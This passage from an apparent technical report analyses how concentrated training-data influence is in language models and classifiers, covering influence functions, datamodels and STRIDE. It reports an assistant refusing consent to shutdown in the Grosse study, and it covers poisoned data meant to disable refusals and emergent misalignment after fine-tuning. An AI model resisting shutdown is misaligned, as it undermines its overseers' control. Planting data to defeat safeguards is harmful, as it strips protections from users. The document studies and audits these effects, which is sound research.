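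*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* applies this procedure to economic studies. In a trial of microcredit with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score with a magnitude of 4.95, larger than that of the estimate itself. Dropping that household and rerunning the regression changed the effect to +0.4. Dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant effect of +7.03.

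The paper attributes such fragility mainly to an effect that is small relative to the overall spread of the scores, and much less to the shape of their tail. For a given spread, deleting a fixed fraction of the data changes the result most when the deleted points all have equal scores. A refusal could therefore be fragile without being concentrated in a few examples, if the examples supporting it only narrowly outweigh strong opposing ones. The count still assumes that effects add up, which is least safe for the top-scoring examples, so the auditor has to retrain the model to confirm it.

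### Searching for planted data

A search for planted data needs only the examples with the highest influence scores. An attacker's examples have to push the model toward the attacker's goal, and if there are few of them, they have to push strongly. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reports that planted examples had far more influence on the targeted prediction than clean ones, both in a poisoning attack on an image classifier and in a backdoor attack on a speech recognizer. Its method therefore looks for predictions whose influence scores have an abnormally heavy upper tail.

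Using absolute values here would mix the suspects with strong opponents, such as clean examples that give the normal answer to a similar prompt. The share of the positive total is also a poor signal, because of cancellation. In the toy case, the fifty examples make up only 9 percent of that total, but they are easy to spot because each scores a hundred times as much as a typical example.

The lower tail can serve as a rough control. If the small scores are symmetric noise, every positive score should have a negative counterpart of about the same size, but the fifty have none. This check works less well for an ordinary refusal, where strong opponents may be real and would make equally strong proponents look like noise.

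The investigator also has to choose a behavior function that measures the behavior the suspected attack would cause. If someone planted data to disable a refusal, those examples have large negative scores for refusing, and an investigator who keeps only the positive scores will discard them. The function should measure compliance instead, so that the planted examples rank at the top.

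## How skewed are influence-function scores in language models?

Grosse and colleagues were the first to measure at large scale how unevenly influence is spread across a language model's training data. They ran EK-FAC on four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence-function work were vision models with 300 million parameters. Each training example was a 512-token sequence from the pretraining data, and the behavior function was the log-probability of a fixed completion after a given prompt.

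Grosse and colleagues call each pair of prompt and completion a query. Some queries state plain facts, such as "Inflation is often measured using" followed by "the Consumer Price Index." Others come from conversations with an AI assistant. In the shutdown query, a user tells the assistant that the experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the training sequences with the most influence on this reply included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

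The assistant was a fine-tuned model, larger than any of the four models the researchers analyzed. The scores therefore show which texts made a pretrained model able to give the reply, but not why the assistant chose it. This limits their use in auditing refusals, because fine-tuning can change which replies a model prefers.

### Large shares, small scores

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. These figures may be too low because of the cancellation effect. If all sequences had equal scores, the top 1 percent would account for 1 percent of the influence, but scores that were pure noise would also put its share above 1 percent.

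The researchers scanned about 5 million sequences to study the tail of the distribution and at least 10 million for most other purposes, so the top 1 percent contains at least 50,000 sequences, with over 25 million tokens in total. The top 1 percent's share of the influence is also a poor guide to how that influence is divided within the group. If the share is 52 percent in a scan of 5 million, the effective number could be about 4, if one sequence has nearly all of the group's influence, or about 180,000, if the scores are equal within the top 1 percent and equal outside it.

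The scores are too small for a few sequences to account for a whole reply, at least for the queries with published scores. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. An influence of 0.1 raises the probability by about a tenth. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A reply of several sentences contains far more information than a score of 1 represents. If training had to raise the reply's log-probability by 50, and effects added up, it would take 500 sequences with an influence of 0.1 each.

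Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but that the influence is still diffuse. Both can be true because a small fraction of a pretraining corpus is a very large number of sequences.

Low scores do not rule out memorization, however. When the query was Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, all of the top 100 sequences contained a nearly identical passage, but the top one had an influence of only 0.009. Presumably the model had seen the line so often that one more copy made almost no difference, which is the redundancy problem again. Reading the sequences gives better evidence against copying. Grosse and colleagues searched for training text that shared many words with the assistant's replies and found no clearly copied sentences except famous passages.

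The scores were also larger in the smallest model. In the 810-million-parameter model, a blog post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination had an influence of 2.57 on a joke answer in which Justin Bieber, as prime minister of Canada, makes Nickelback the official government band. That influence is enough to multiply the answer's probability by 13. For three other queries, the leading sequence's score fell from 0.68 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest, from 0.23 to 0.09, and from 0.12 to 0.06. Three queries are too few to establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from one model size hold at another.

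### The shape of the tail

To study the most influential sequences, Grosse and colleagues took the top 500 of about 5 million scores and tried several standard curves. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the fraction of scores above *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{m}\right)^{-k} \quad \text{for } x \ge m,$$

where *m* is the lowest score in the fitted tail and *k* is the exponent. Doubling *x* always divides the fraction by $2^k$, however high *x* already is, so a lower *k* means a heavier tail with more extreme scores. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line.

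The paper's main text reports that a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the power law, but the results in the appendix are mixed. The test measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, then counts how often artificial data generated from the curve have a larger gap. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, consider a power law plausible if this happens more than 10 percent of the time. Of eight queries, five pass, with results between 43 and 92 percent; one is right at the threshold; and two, including the query about water, fail at 1 percent.

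Passing the test only shows that the data are consistent with a power law. Clauset and colleagues also recommend comparing the power law with other distributions, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Grosse and colleagues compared the power law with six alternatives, but not the log-normal. This omission matters because a log-normal can look much like a power law over a limited range, yet its variance is always finite.

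### Two readings of the same exponent

Grosse and colleagues report exponents of 2.1 for a version of a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for the shutdown query and 2.57 for the water query. However, they mix two conventions for stating an exponent.

One convention is to report *k* from the formula above. The other is to report the exponent of the density, the curve that shows how common scores are near each value. The density is proportional to $x^{-(k+1)}$, so its exponent is larger by one. The paper's distribution function treats the reported exponent as *k*, which would make *k* equal to 2.1 for the paperclip query. But the paper also reports an infinite standard deviation for all three queries. This requires *k* to be 2 or less, so 2.1 would have to be the density exponent, making *k* equal to 1.1.

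The difference is large, as we can see by working out the share of the total held by the top fraction *q* of a power-law tail:

1. The cut-off $x_q$ for the top fraction satisfies $(x_q/m)^{-k} = q$, so $x_q = m\,q^{-1/k}$.
2. If *k* is above 1, the mean of the whole tail is $km/(k-1)$.
3. The scores above $x_q$ follow the same power law with a higher starting point, so their mean is $k x_q/(k-1)$.
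4. The top share is the fraction *q* times the ratio of the two means, which is $q\,x_q/m$, or

$$\text{top share} = q^{\,1-1/k}.$$

The Lorenz curve follows directly. The lowest fraction *p* of the scores holds whatever the top 1 − *p* does not, so $L(p) = 1 - (1-p)^{1-1/k}$. The area under this curve is $(k-1)/(2k-1)$, and the Gini coefficient is one minus twice that area:

$$G = \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

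Here are the results for the three queries under each reading.

| Query | Reported exponent | Top 1% share if it is *k* | Gini if it is *k* | Top 1% share if it is *k* + 1 | Gini if it is *k* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.10 | 9% | 0.31 | 66% | 0.83 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 8% | 0.28 | 37% | 0.64 |
| Water (poor fit) | 2.57 | 6% | 0.24 | 19% | 0.47 |

The density reading, in the last two columns, is probably correct, and the mistake is most likely in the printed formula. This reading makes the paper's statements about infinite moments true and matches the convention of Clauset and colleagues, whose threshold the paper uses. It also explains why the paper requires the exponent to be above 1, since this is necessary for a density exponent, whereas *k* only has to be positive.

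The scores themselves would show whether *k* is 1.1 or 2.1, because the highest of 500 scores should typically be about 280 times the lowest if *k* = 1.1, compared with about 19 times if *k* = 2.1.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) estimates a density exponent of 2.09 for the largest American fortunes. If the exponent for the paperclip query is also a density exponent, the influence of its top sequences is about as unequally distributed as wealth among the richest Americans.

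### What the tail can and cannot tell an auditor

The 66 percent in the table isn't comparable with the 12 to 52 percent that Grosse and colleagues measured directly. Their figures cover the whole scan, while the table describes only the fitted tail of 500 sequences, the top 1 percent of which is five sequences.

The formula also describes an unlimited number of scores, but a set of only 500 usually lacks extremely high ones. If we place each score at roughly its typical value, $m(500/r)^{1/k}$ for the score at rank *r* from the top, the top five hold about 27 percent of the tail's total when *k* is 1.1 and about 7 percent when *k* is 2.1. The highest score alone holds about 11 percent when *k* is 1.1, which is consistent with the researchers' remark that they never saw one sequence dominate.

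Small errors in the estimated exponent *k* also change the top 1 percent's theoretical share substantially. By Clauset and colleagues' formula, the standard error of an exponent estimated from 500 scores is about $k/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.05 when *k* is 1.1. Lowering *k* by one standard error raises the share from 66 percent to 80 percent, and raising *k* by the same amount reduces it to 55 percent.

The part of the corpus that nobody searched is a more serious concern. Newman shows that the highest of *n* draws from a power law grows roughly in proportion to $n^{1/k}$. If the full corpus is a hundred times as large as the scan and follows the same power law, its highest score would be about 66 times the highest in the scan for *k* = 1.1, or 9 times for *k* = 2.1. A top score of 0.05 in the scan would then correspond to 3.3 or 0.45 in the corpus.

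Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found. They found no scores above 1 in the sequences they scanned, but the whole corpus might contain some for the queries with the heaviest tails. However, real scores can't follow a power law upward forever.

### Why the Gini coefficient understates heavy tails

Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, points out that a power law with *k* = 1.5 has the same Gini coefficient, 0.5, as every exponential distribution. Yet the power law has infinite variance, and its top 1 percent holds 22 percent of the total. An exponential distribution has a thin tail, in which very high scores are extremely rare, and its top 1 percent holds 6 percent.

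This happens because the Gini coefficient depends on ranks. That can be an advantage for incomes, because one mistyped salary won't distort the result, but in attribution the auditor is often looking for the extreme scores.

Inoua proposes dividing the variance by the mean of the squared scores instead. This index equals one minus the ratio of the effective number to *n*, so it rescales a measure we already have. As the number of scores grows, the index approaches 1 for every power law with *k* below 2, so in a large enough sample its values for tails with exponents of 1.1 and 1.9 are almost the same.

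The same reasoning shows how the effective number behaves. It equals the square of the sum of the scores, divided by the sum of their squares. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the sum grows in proportion to *n*, but a few enormous scores dominate the sum of squares, which grows like $n^{2/k}$. The effective number therefore grows like

$$n^{\,2-2/k}.$$

With *k* = 1.1, the exponent is only 0.18, so scanning ten times as much data raises the effective number by about half. If the scores had finite variance, it would rise about tenfold. The earlier warning that the effective number shrinks roughly in proportion to the sample therefore doesn't apply to very heavy tails. With *k* = 1.1, a random 1 percent sample would typically give an effective number too low by a factor of about 2.3, compared with about 100 for scores with finite variance.

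### Measuring concentration from a sample

A scan of 5 million sequences is a sample from a larger corpus, and heavy tails make samples look more equal than the corpus they come from. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo simulated this for the Gini coefficient in *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017), and Taleb and Douady did the same for top shares in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014). Both papers used a power law with *k* = 1.1, which is also the value for the paperclip query on the density reading.

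| Scores in the sample | Average Gini (true value 0.833) | Average share of top 1% (true value 0.658) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.405 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.486 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 0.539 |
| 1 million | 0.790 | 0.581 |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 0.592 |

The bias remains even with ten million scores. The top share also varies widely between samples. With 1,000 scores, its standard deviation is 16 percentage points, so one sample might give 25 percent and the next 55 percent.

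The bias arises partly because most samples miss the rarest and largest scores. The occasional sample that includes a giant score doesn't make up for this on average, because that score adds to both the top group's total and the overall total. The top group's share can't exceed 100 percent, so each further increase in the giant score raises the share by less. Taleb and Douady identify this flattening as the main source of the bias.

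An auditor who ignores the bias can easily see trends that don't exist. If a team scans 1 million sequences this year and 10 million next year, concentration may appear to rise even though the model and data haven't changed. Comparisons between models should therefore use scans of the same size. A team that divides a corpus among fifty machines and averages the results will tend to underestimate concentration, because, as Taleb and Douady prove, the expected top share of a pooled sample is at least as high as the weighted average of the expected shares in its parts.

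Fontanari and colleagues suggest estimating the exponent first and then calculating the Gini from it. This method had no visible bias in their simulation, even with 1,000 scores, but they had drawn those scores from an exact power law. In Grosse and colleagues' data, the power law describes at best the top 0.01 percent of scores, and a Gini for the whole corpus also depends on the other 99.99 percent. The measured range of 12 to 52 percent is probably somewhat too low for the heavy-tailed queries because of sampling, but the fitted exponents alone aren't enough to calculate by how much.

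This bias is a problem for pretraining data, where scoring every example takes too much compute. It doesn't arise when an auditor scores every example in a fine-tuning set, because the index is then computed from all the scores.

### How large can one example's influence be?

A power law has no upper limit, but there are theoretical reasons to expect one for influence. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, study the exact leave-one-out effect of an example on a model's prediction. They assume that the data come from a model of the same form as the one being trained, with true parameters $\beta^*$. Write $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$ for the length of that list of parameters, treated as a vector. With probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows, every training example's influence on a given prediction is at most

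$$C\,\frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2}{n} \times (\text{a power of } \log n),$$

where *C* is a constant. If the prediction concerns a new example that is independent of the training data, the limit is lower, at roughly $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$. The higher limit is nearly exact. Under one further assumption, every training example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example is at least a constant times $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$.

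An example can therefore influence its own prediction about $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$ times as much as an unrelated one can, and Tong and colleagues expect $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$ to be much larger than 1 in big models. Between these extremes, under mild conditions, influence is proportional to the correlation between the training and test examples. This suggests one source of skew, because a query that closely resembles a few training examples and little else should get a few high scores and many low ones.

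In a small simulation with 200 parameters, the gap between an example's influence on itself and its influence on unrelated examples was modest. The 5th percentile of self-influence was 1.7 times the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated examples.

The theorem can't give a numerical ceiling for a language model. It doesn't specify the constant, and it allows $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ to grow almost as fast as *n*, in which case the ceiling hardly falls as the dataset grows. The proof assumes independent training examples, but real corpora are full of near-copies. It also assumes features with tails about as thin as a bell curve's, which excludes one of the most obvious sources of heavy-tailed scores.

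The most restrictive assumption is that the model has fewer parameters than training examples. If each 512-token sequence counts as one example, a 52-billion-parameter model would need more than 26 trillion tokens of training data to meet this assumption. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model on a few thousand conversations involves far more parameters than examples, and Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of that case. The bounds are least informative for fine-tuning, where a single example could plausibly have the most influence.

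## How skewed is attribution when it is inferred from subsets of the data?

Datamodels infer attribution scores by comparing many models trained on different subsets of the data, without the curvature approximations that influence functions need. If attribution still looks skewed under this method, those approximations probably didn't cause the skew. But datamodels can also create skew, because the usual fitting procedure sets many scores to exactly zero.

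### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They fitted a separate datamodel for each test image, as follows:

1. Train a small image classifier from scratch on a random half of the training images. Do this 300,000 times, with a new random half each time. One run takes 17 seconds on a single A100 processor.
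2. Show the test image to every classifier and record the margin, which is positive when the classifier gets the image right.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of images each classifier saw. This gives one weight per training image.

The same 300,000 classifiers serve for every test image, so only the last two steps need repeating. The regression chooses the weights that minimize

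$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f_j - w_0 - \sum_{i \in S_j} w_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $f_j$ is the margin of the *j*-th classifier, $S_j$ is the subset it trained on, and *m* is the number of classifiers. The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total absolute size of the weights. Statisticians call this combination the LASSO.

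The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each test image, the researchers tried 100 values of λ and kept the one that best predicted the margins of 50,000 classifiers held out of the fit. Without a penalty, the regression fits noise. Using all 300,000 classifiers with λ = 0 gave worse predictions on new subsets than using only 10,000 with a well-chosen λ.

A linear datamodel can only capture additive effects. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient way to estimate the error of the best possible linear datamodel without fitting it. It is sensible to estimate this error before measuring how concentrated the weights are, since their distribution means little if they don't predict the behavior.

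### Data support

Ilyas and colleagues used their datamodels to estimate how many training images would have to be removed before a prediction failed. They defined the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the average margin negative. This applies the removal question from the start of the report to a single prediction.

Finding the exact smallest set of training images whose removal flips a prediction would require trying every subset, so the researchers used the datamodel to guide their search. For each of 300 random test images, they removed the 10 training images with the highest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on up to 1,280. After each removal, they trained 20 classifiers on the remaining images and averaged their margins. They then interpolated between these averages to estimate how many images they would have to remove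 for the margin to reach zero.

The first estimates were slightly too low. When the researchers removed exactly the estimated number of images and retrained, only 67 percent of the test images flipped to a wrong answer. When they increased every estimate by a fifth, 92 percent flipped. Each flip shows that removing that many images is enough, so the estimate is an upper bound on the smallest number that would work.

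For about half of the test images, the estimated support was 250 training images or fewer, or half a percent of the data. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as below 200.) For a fifth of them, it was under 40. These numbers are small even compared with the 5,000 training images in each class. However, classifiers trained on all the data get only 93 percent of test images right, so some of the most fragile predictions may have been close to failing anyway.

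Near-copies in the training data probably explain some of this fragility, because a prediction that relies on a near-copy may fail when that image is removed. The researchers asked crowd workers to compare test images with the training images that had the highest weights. For roughly 10 percent of test images, most of the workers who looked found a training image of the same scene.

The ranking method strongly affects how many removals seem necessary. The researchers estimated that flipping a fifth of the test images would take 40 removals each when the datamodel chose which images to remove, but more than 600 each with the best alternative ranking they tested. An auditor who removes 600 poorly chosen examples and sees no change could wrongly conclude that a behavior is robust.

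Changing labels does more damage than removing images. The researchers relabeled the images with the highest weights as the wrong class that the classifiers already ranked highest, and relabeling 35 images was enough to flip half of the predictions. This makes sense because relabeling an image removes evidence for the right class and also adds evidence for the wrong one. Data support can therefore overstate how many examples an attacker needs to control if the attacker can edit examples as well as delete them.

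### Fragile is not the same as concentrated

A prediction can have a small data support because it was close to flipping, not because the weights are unequal. Suppose 1,000 training images each raise the margin of a test image by 0.01, and no other image has any effect. If the margin starts at 0.5, removing just over 50 of the 1,000 images flips the prediction. If the margin starts at 8, flipping the prediction requires removing just over 800. The Gini coefficient of the weights is the same in both cases.

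Ilyas and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses the margin directly. For each test image, they added up the highest weights until the sum exceeded the image's average margin, then counted how many training images that took. These counts correlated strongly with the estimates from retraining. The earlier measure of how fragile a refusal is uses the same rule.

Economists have a measure similar to data support. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* defines the "Perturbation-Inducing Proportion" of a finding as the smallest fraction of the data whose removal changes the result by a chosen amount, such as enough to reverse its sign. An exact search is infeasible here too. Checking every way to drop four of 400 data points would take over 33 years if each analysis took one second. The paper therefore approximates the answer with the same rule, adding up the largest influence scores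 until their total predicts the chosen change, and then reruns the analysis once without those points.

If the rerun reverses the finding, it proves that removing a set of that size is enough to reverse it. A test image whose classification flips after retraining proves the same for a classifier. One rerun is enough for an ordinary regression because the calculation has no randomness. Training a neural network involves randomness, so Ilyas and colleagues averaged over 20 classifiers for each removal.

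The economic results vary as widely as the image results. In a trial of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1 percent of the data reverses the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes. Other findings that the paper examines hold when 5 or even 10 percent of the data is removed.

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same count to studies of gene activity. It acknowledges that the approximation can fail when many data points must be removed, but argues that a finding is not a concern if changing it takes that many removals. That argument is weaker for training data, because sums of scores understate the effect of deleting a cluster of near-copies. Removing a much smaller set may therefore end the behavior even when the predicted count is in the thousands.

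### What the penalty does to the scores

Data support can be checked directly by retraining, so doubts about the penalty don't undermine it. There is no such check for a Gini coefficient of the weights, which the penalty affects in two ways.

Both are easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose there are so many classifiers that the regression can assess each training image separately. Let $\hat w_i$ be the weight it would give image *i* without a penalty. With subsets that each contain half the data, the part of the objective that depends on $w_i$ is

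$$\tfrac14 (w_i - \hat w_i)^2 + \lambda |w_i|,$$

and its minimum is at

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \hat w_i - 2\lambda & \text{if } \hat w_i > 2\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{if } |\hat w_i| \le 2\lambda,\\ \hat w_i + 2\lambda & \text{if } \hat w_i < -2\lambda. \end{cases}$$

The penalty replaces every weight smaller than 2λ with zero and moves every other weight toward zero by 2λ. For example, if five images have unpenalized weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 2λ is 1.5, the penalized weights are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.45. Only part of this increase comes from the zero, because subtracting the same amount from the other weights also makes them more unequal, just as adding the same amount would make them less unequal.

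The larger danger is that a cut-off can remove many small effects at once. If 10,000 images each raise a margin by 0.0005, they contribute 5 in total, which could be most of the margin. With a cut-off of 0.001, each gets a weight of zero, and the datamodel assigns their combined effect to the constant $w_0$. The resulting Lorenz curve would make it look as if all the influence came from a few images.

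Subset size also affects how skewed the attribution appears, as the case of the fifty interchangeable examples showed. Ilyas and colleagues report that datamodels had fewer non-zero weights when each classifier was trained on a larger share of the data. For one test image, datamodels based on 10 percent subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that those based on 50 percent subsets missed. Any concentration index for a datamodel should therefore be reported with the subset size.

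### Gini coefficients for language models

Nobody can pretrain a large language model 300,000 times. Dagli and colleagues replace the retraining with a simulation in their method, STRIDE:

1. Assign each training example to 10 of 1,000 random subsets.
2. Leave the language model itself unchanged, and train a small add-on for each subset. The add-on adjusts the model's outputs so that it predicts that subset's text better, as further training on the subset might. Training also discourages changes to predictions on other text and encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.
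3. Apply each add-on to a query and record how much it reduces the model's loss. This gives 1,000 measurements per query.
4. Use the LASSO to divide those measurements among the individual training examples.

Ilyas and colleagues had six classifiers for every training image. The largest STRIDE run had 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million examples, or about 11,400 unknown scores per measurement. Infinitely many sets of scores would fit those measurements, so the method chooses among them by assuming that only a few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues draw on a theorem from compressive sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. If effects add up exactly and only about 50 examples have any influence, roughly 617 measurements should be enough to find those examples, ignoring a constant factor.

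The median of 53 to 56 non-zero scores per query in the pretrained models is weak evidence for the assumption, because the penalty could have produced it. The researchers set λ to 80 percent of the value at which every score would be zero. In the simplified case above, an example would keep a non-zero score only if its unpenalized score were more than 80 percent of the highest, so an example three quarters as influential as the top one would score zero. Ilyas and colleagues at least chose λ by testing predictions on held-out classifiers, whereas the 80 percent rule applies to every query regardless of the data.

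Dagli and colleagues say the penalty enforces sparsity in the language-model scores. But they also support their assumption of sparsity by citing how concentrated the recovered scores are in small image classifiers. That reasoning is circular unless the scores are still concentrated without the penalty.

### The pretraining figures

The reported Gini coefficients rise steadily from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, but the larger models also trained on more text, so the rise may not mean that attribution becomes more concentrated as models grow. By the formula for irrelevant data, doubling the corpus with examples that score zero halves the gap between the Gini and 1. The last column below applies that formula to the smallest model's Gini, assuming that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

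| Parameters | Training tokens | Reported Gini | Gini expected from corpus size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 2.7 billion | 0.9883 | (starting point) |
| 537 million | 5.8 billion | 0.9946 | 0.9946 |
| 897 million | 10.9 billion | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion | 0.9982 | 0.9983 |

Corpus size explains the whole trend to within 0.0002. The figures therefore give no sign that larger models depend on fewer examples.

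As the earlier check showed, all four values are also lower than their share of zeros allows. Counting a few queries with only zero scores as 0 in the average would not explain this, because each such query among 500 would lower the average by 0.002, and none of the four values is below 1 by a multiple of 0.002. The calculation may have covered only a small part of each corpus, or a few queries may have had very many non-zero scores and the reported share of zeros may be a median.

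### The fine-tuning figures

Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on the safety dataset SafeRLHF and on three general instruction datasets, FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu. The three general datasets have Gini coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89, far above the 0.118 reported for SafeRLHF. Taken at face value, this difference would mean that safety behavior depends almost equally on a very large number of examples.

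The share of zeros already rules out the SafeRLHF figure for the full set of scores. Adding the share of the top tenth gives a stricter test for the other datasets. Let *z* be the share of scores that are exactly zero and *T* the share of the total held by the top tenth. The Lorenz curve stays at zero until *z*, passes through the height 1 − *T* at 90 percent of the examples, and ends at 1. Because the curve never bends downward, it can't rise above the straight lines joining those points. The area under those lines gives

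$$G \ge T - 0.1 + z\,(1 - T).$$

| Dataset | Exact zeros | Share of top tenth | Reported Gini | Lowest possible Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 67% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca | 68% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Tulu | 60% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SafeRLHF | 68% | 18% | 0.12 | 0.68 |

For SafeRLHF, the top tenth's share is inconsistent with the share of zeros, so its entry in the last column uses only the share of zeros. Only Alpaca passes. FLAN and Tulu fail narrowly, which could happen if the published figures are averages over queries that differ widely. Averaging can't explain SafeRLHF's failure, because for any query with a non-zero score, the Gini is at least the share of zeros, and the median query has 80,672 non-zero scores.

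In all four datasets, the Gini can also depend on which of several equally good solutions the LASSO returns. Suppose a subset contains two examples and reduces the loss by 1. The LASSO can give both examples a score of 0.5, or give one of them 1 and the other 0. Both solutions predict the same response and incur the same penalty, but the Gini is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Such ties must exist whenever the non-zero scores outnumber the measurements, because some combination of increases and decreases in those scores then leaves every predicted response unchanged. This combination can't change the penalty either. If it raised the penalty, the opposite combination would lower it, and the original scores would not have been the best solution. Shifting the scores this way can therefore bring one of them to zero, and the process can be repeated with the rest until the non-zero scores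 no longer outnumber the measurements.

The median FLAN query has 32,873 non-zero scores, estimated from at most 1,000 measurements. An equally good solution would have at most 1,000 non-zero scores among the 100,000 examples, and so a Gini coefficient of at least 0.99. The same measurements are compatible with Gini coefficients of both 0.80 and 0.99, and the published value depends on where the software happened to stop. The same is true of Alpaca, Tulu and SafeRLHF.

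The paper probably used 1,000 subsets to fit scores for SafeRLHF's 251,963 examples, since its list of settings gives that number for fitting. Even 1,000 subsets are too few to make the scores unique. The paper also describes the examples as evaluated across five subsets, which were probably used only to evaluate the scores. If those five also supplied the measurements for fitting, each example could have only one of 2⁵ = 32 patterns of membership. On average, about 7,900 examples would share each pattern, and the regression could not distinguish between them.

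The SafeRLHF row supports no conclusion about safety data. It isn't evidence that safety behavior is spread evenly over many examples, and it wouldn't be evidence of moderate concentration even if the Gini were corrected to 0.72.

### Finding out whether the zeros are real

One STRIDE experiment shows why a score of zero doesn't prove that an example is irrelevant. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included 100 copies each of mathematics problems from a benchmark. The models then solved 82 to 90 percent of those problems, compared with 10 to 12 percent of problems they had not seen. Yet for some of the copied problems, the training copy that the researchers looked for had a score of exactly zero. The copies presumably shared the effect, but the LASSO can assign nonzero scores to a few of them and zero to the others.

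The simplest estimate without a penalty is a difference of means. Each training example's score is the average margin of the models that saw it minus the average margin of those that did not, and nothing in this calculation forces a score to zero. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with random halves of the data, an unpenalized regression gives almost the same result, apart from a scaling factor.

These differences are noisy, so their Gini coefficient would also be misleading. If the margin has standard deviation σ across models, each difference has a standard error of about 2σ/√*m*, or 0.004σ with 300,000 models. Even if no example had any effect, the absolute differences would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.41.

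A researcher can solve this problem by taking all the examples the LASSO set to zero and estimating their differences of means separately in two new batches of models. If the zeros are real, the two sets of estimates will be unrelated noise. If the two sets are positively correlated, the examples have real effects that the penalty hid. The batches must be new because noise in the original models partly determined which examples the LASSO set to zero.

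This test can't detect a small benefit that every example provides equally. Each subset has a fixed size, so including one example means leaving out another, and equal benefits cancel. Detecting them requires removing many zero-weight examples together and retraining. Ilyas and colleagues did this with random groups of up to 2,560 zero-weight images, about 5 percent of the training set, and the margins barely changed. This is good evidence that the sparsity of their datamodels is not just a product of the penalty, though a larger group of redundant images could still matter.

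Prediction accuracy is weaker evidence of sparsity. With 100,000 classifiers, LASSO weights predicted the margins of new classifiers better than differences of means did, with a rank correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.21. But LASSO's penalty can improve predictions by suppressing noise, even when thousands of small effects are real. It would be fairer to compare LASSO with ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. If LASSO still predicted better, that would be evidence of real sparsity.

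STRIDE has too few measurements to estimate each score reliably without a penalty, but two checks would take less compute than collecting enough of them. One is to repeat the whole procedure with new random subsets and see whether the same 55 or so examples have non-zero scores. The other is to lower λ from 80 percent of its maximum to 40, 20 and 10 percent. If about 55 examples determine the response to a query, the number of non-zero scores should level off near 55. If it keeps climbing toward 1,000, the choice of λ determined the published count.

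## Do a few examples drive refusals or emergent misalignment?

The most direct way to test whether a behavior depends on a few examples is to retrain the model without them, or on them alone. Paulo and colleagues did both for emergent misalignment, and the two tests gave opposite impressions.

### Removing and retaining bad advice

For the experiments on bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B, an open chat model. They fine-tuned it 12 times on each altered version of the dataset, once for each combination of four random starting points and three orderings of the data. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5 percent of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. The table shows the approximate rates afterward.

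| Examples used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | 45% |
| All but a random fifth | 45% |
| All but the highest-scoring fifth | 40% |
| All but the lowest-scoring fifth | Almost 55% |
| A random 5 percent | Slightly above 45% |
| The lowest-scoring 5 percent | 20% |

The last row is also a removal test, because training on the lowest-scoring 5 percent means deleting the other 5,605 examples. The model still gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. The rate stayed near its starting level only when the researchers trained on the lowest-scoring 1 percent (59 examples), and it did so even when they repeated those examples enough to match the number of updates in the full run. Ending the misalignment by deleting the highest-scoring examples first would therefore require deleting more than 95 percent of the data.

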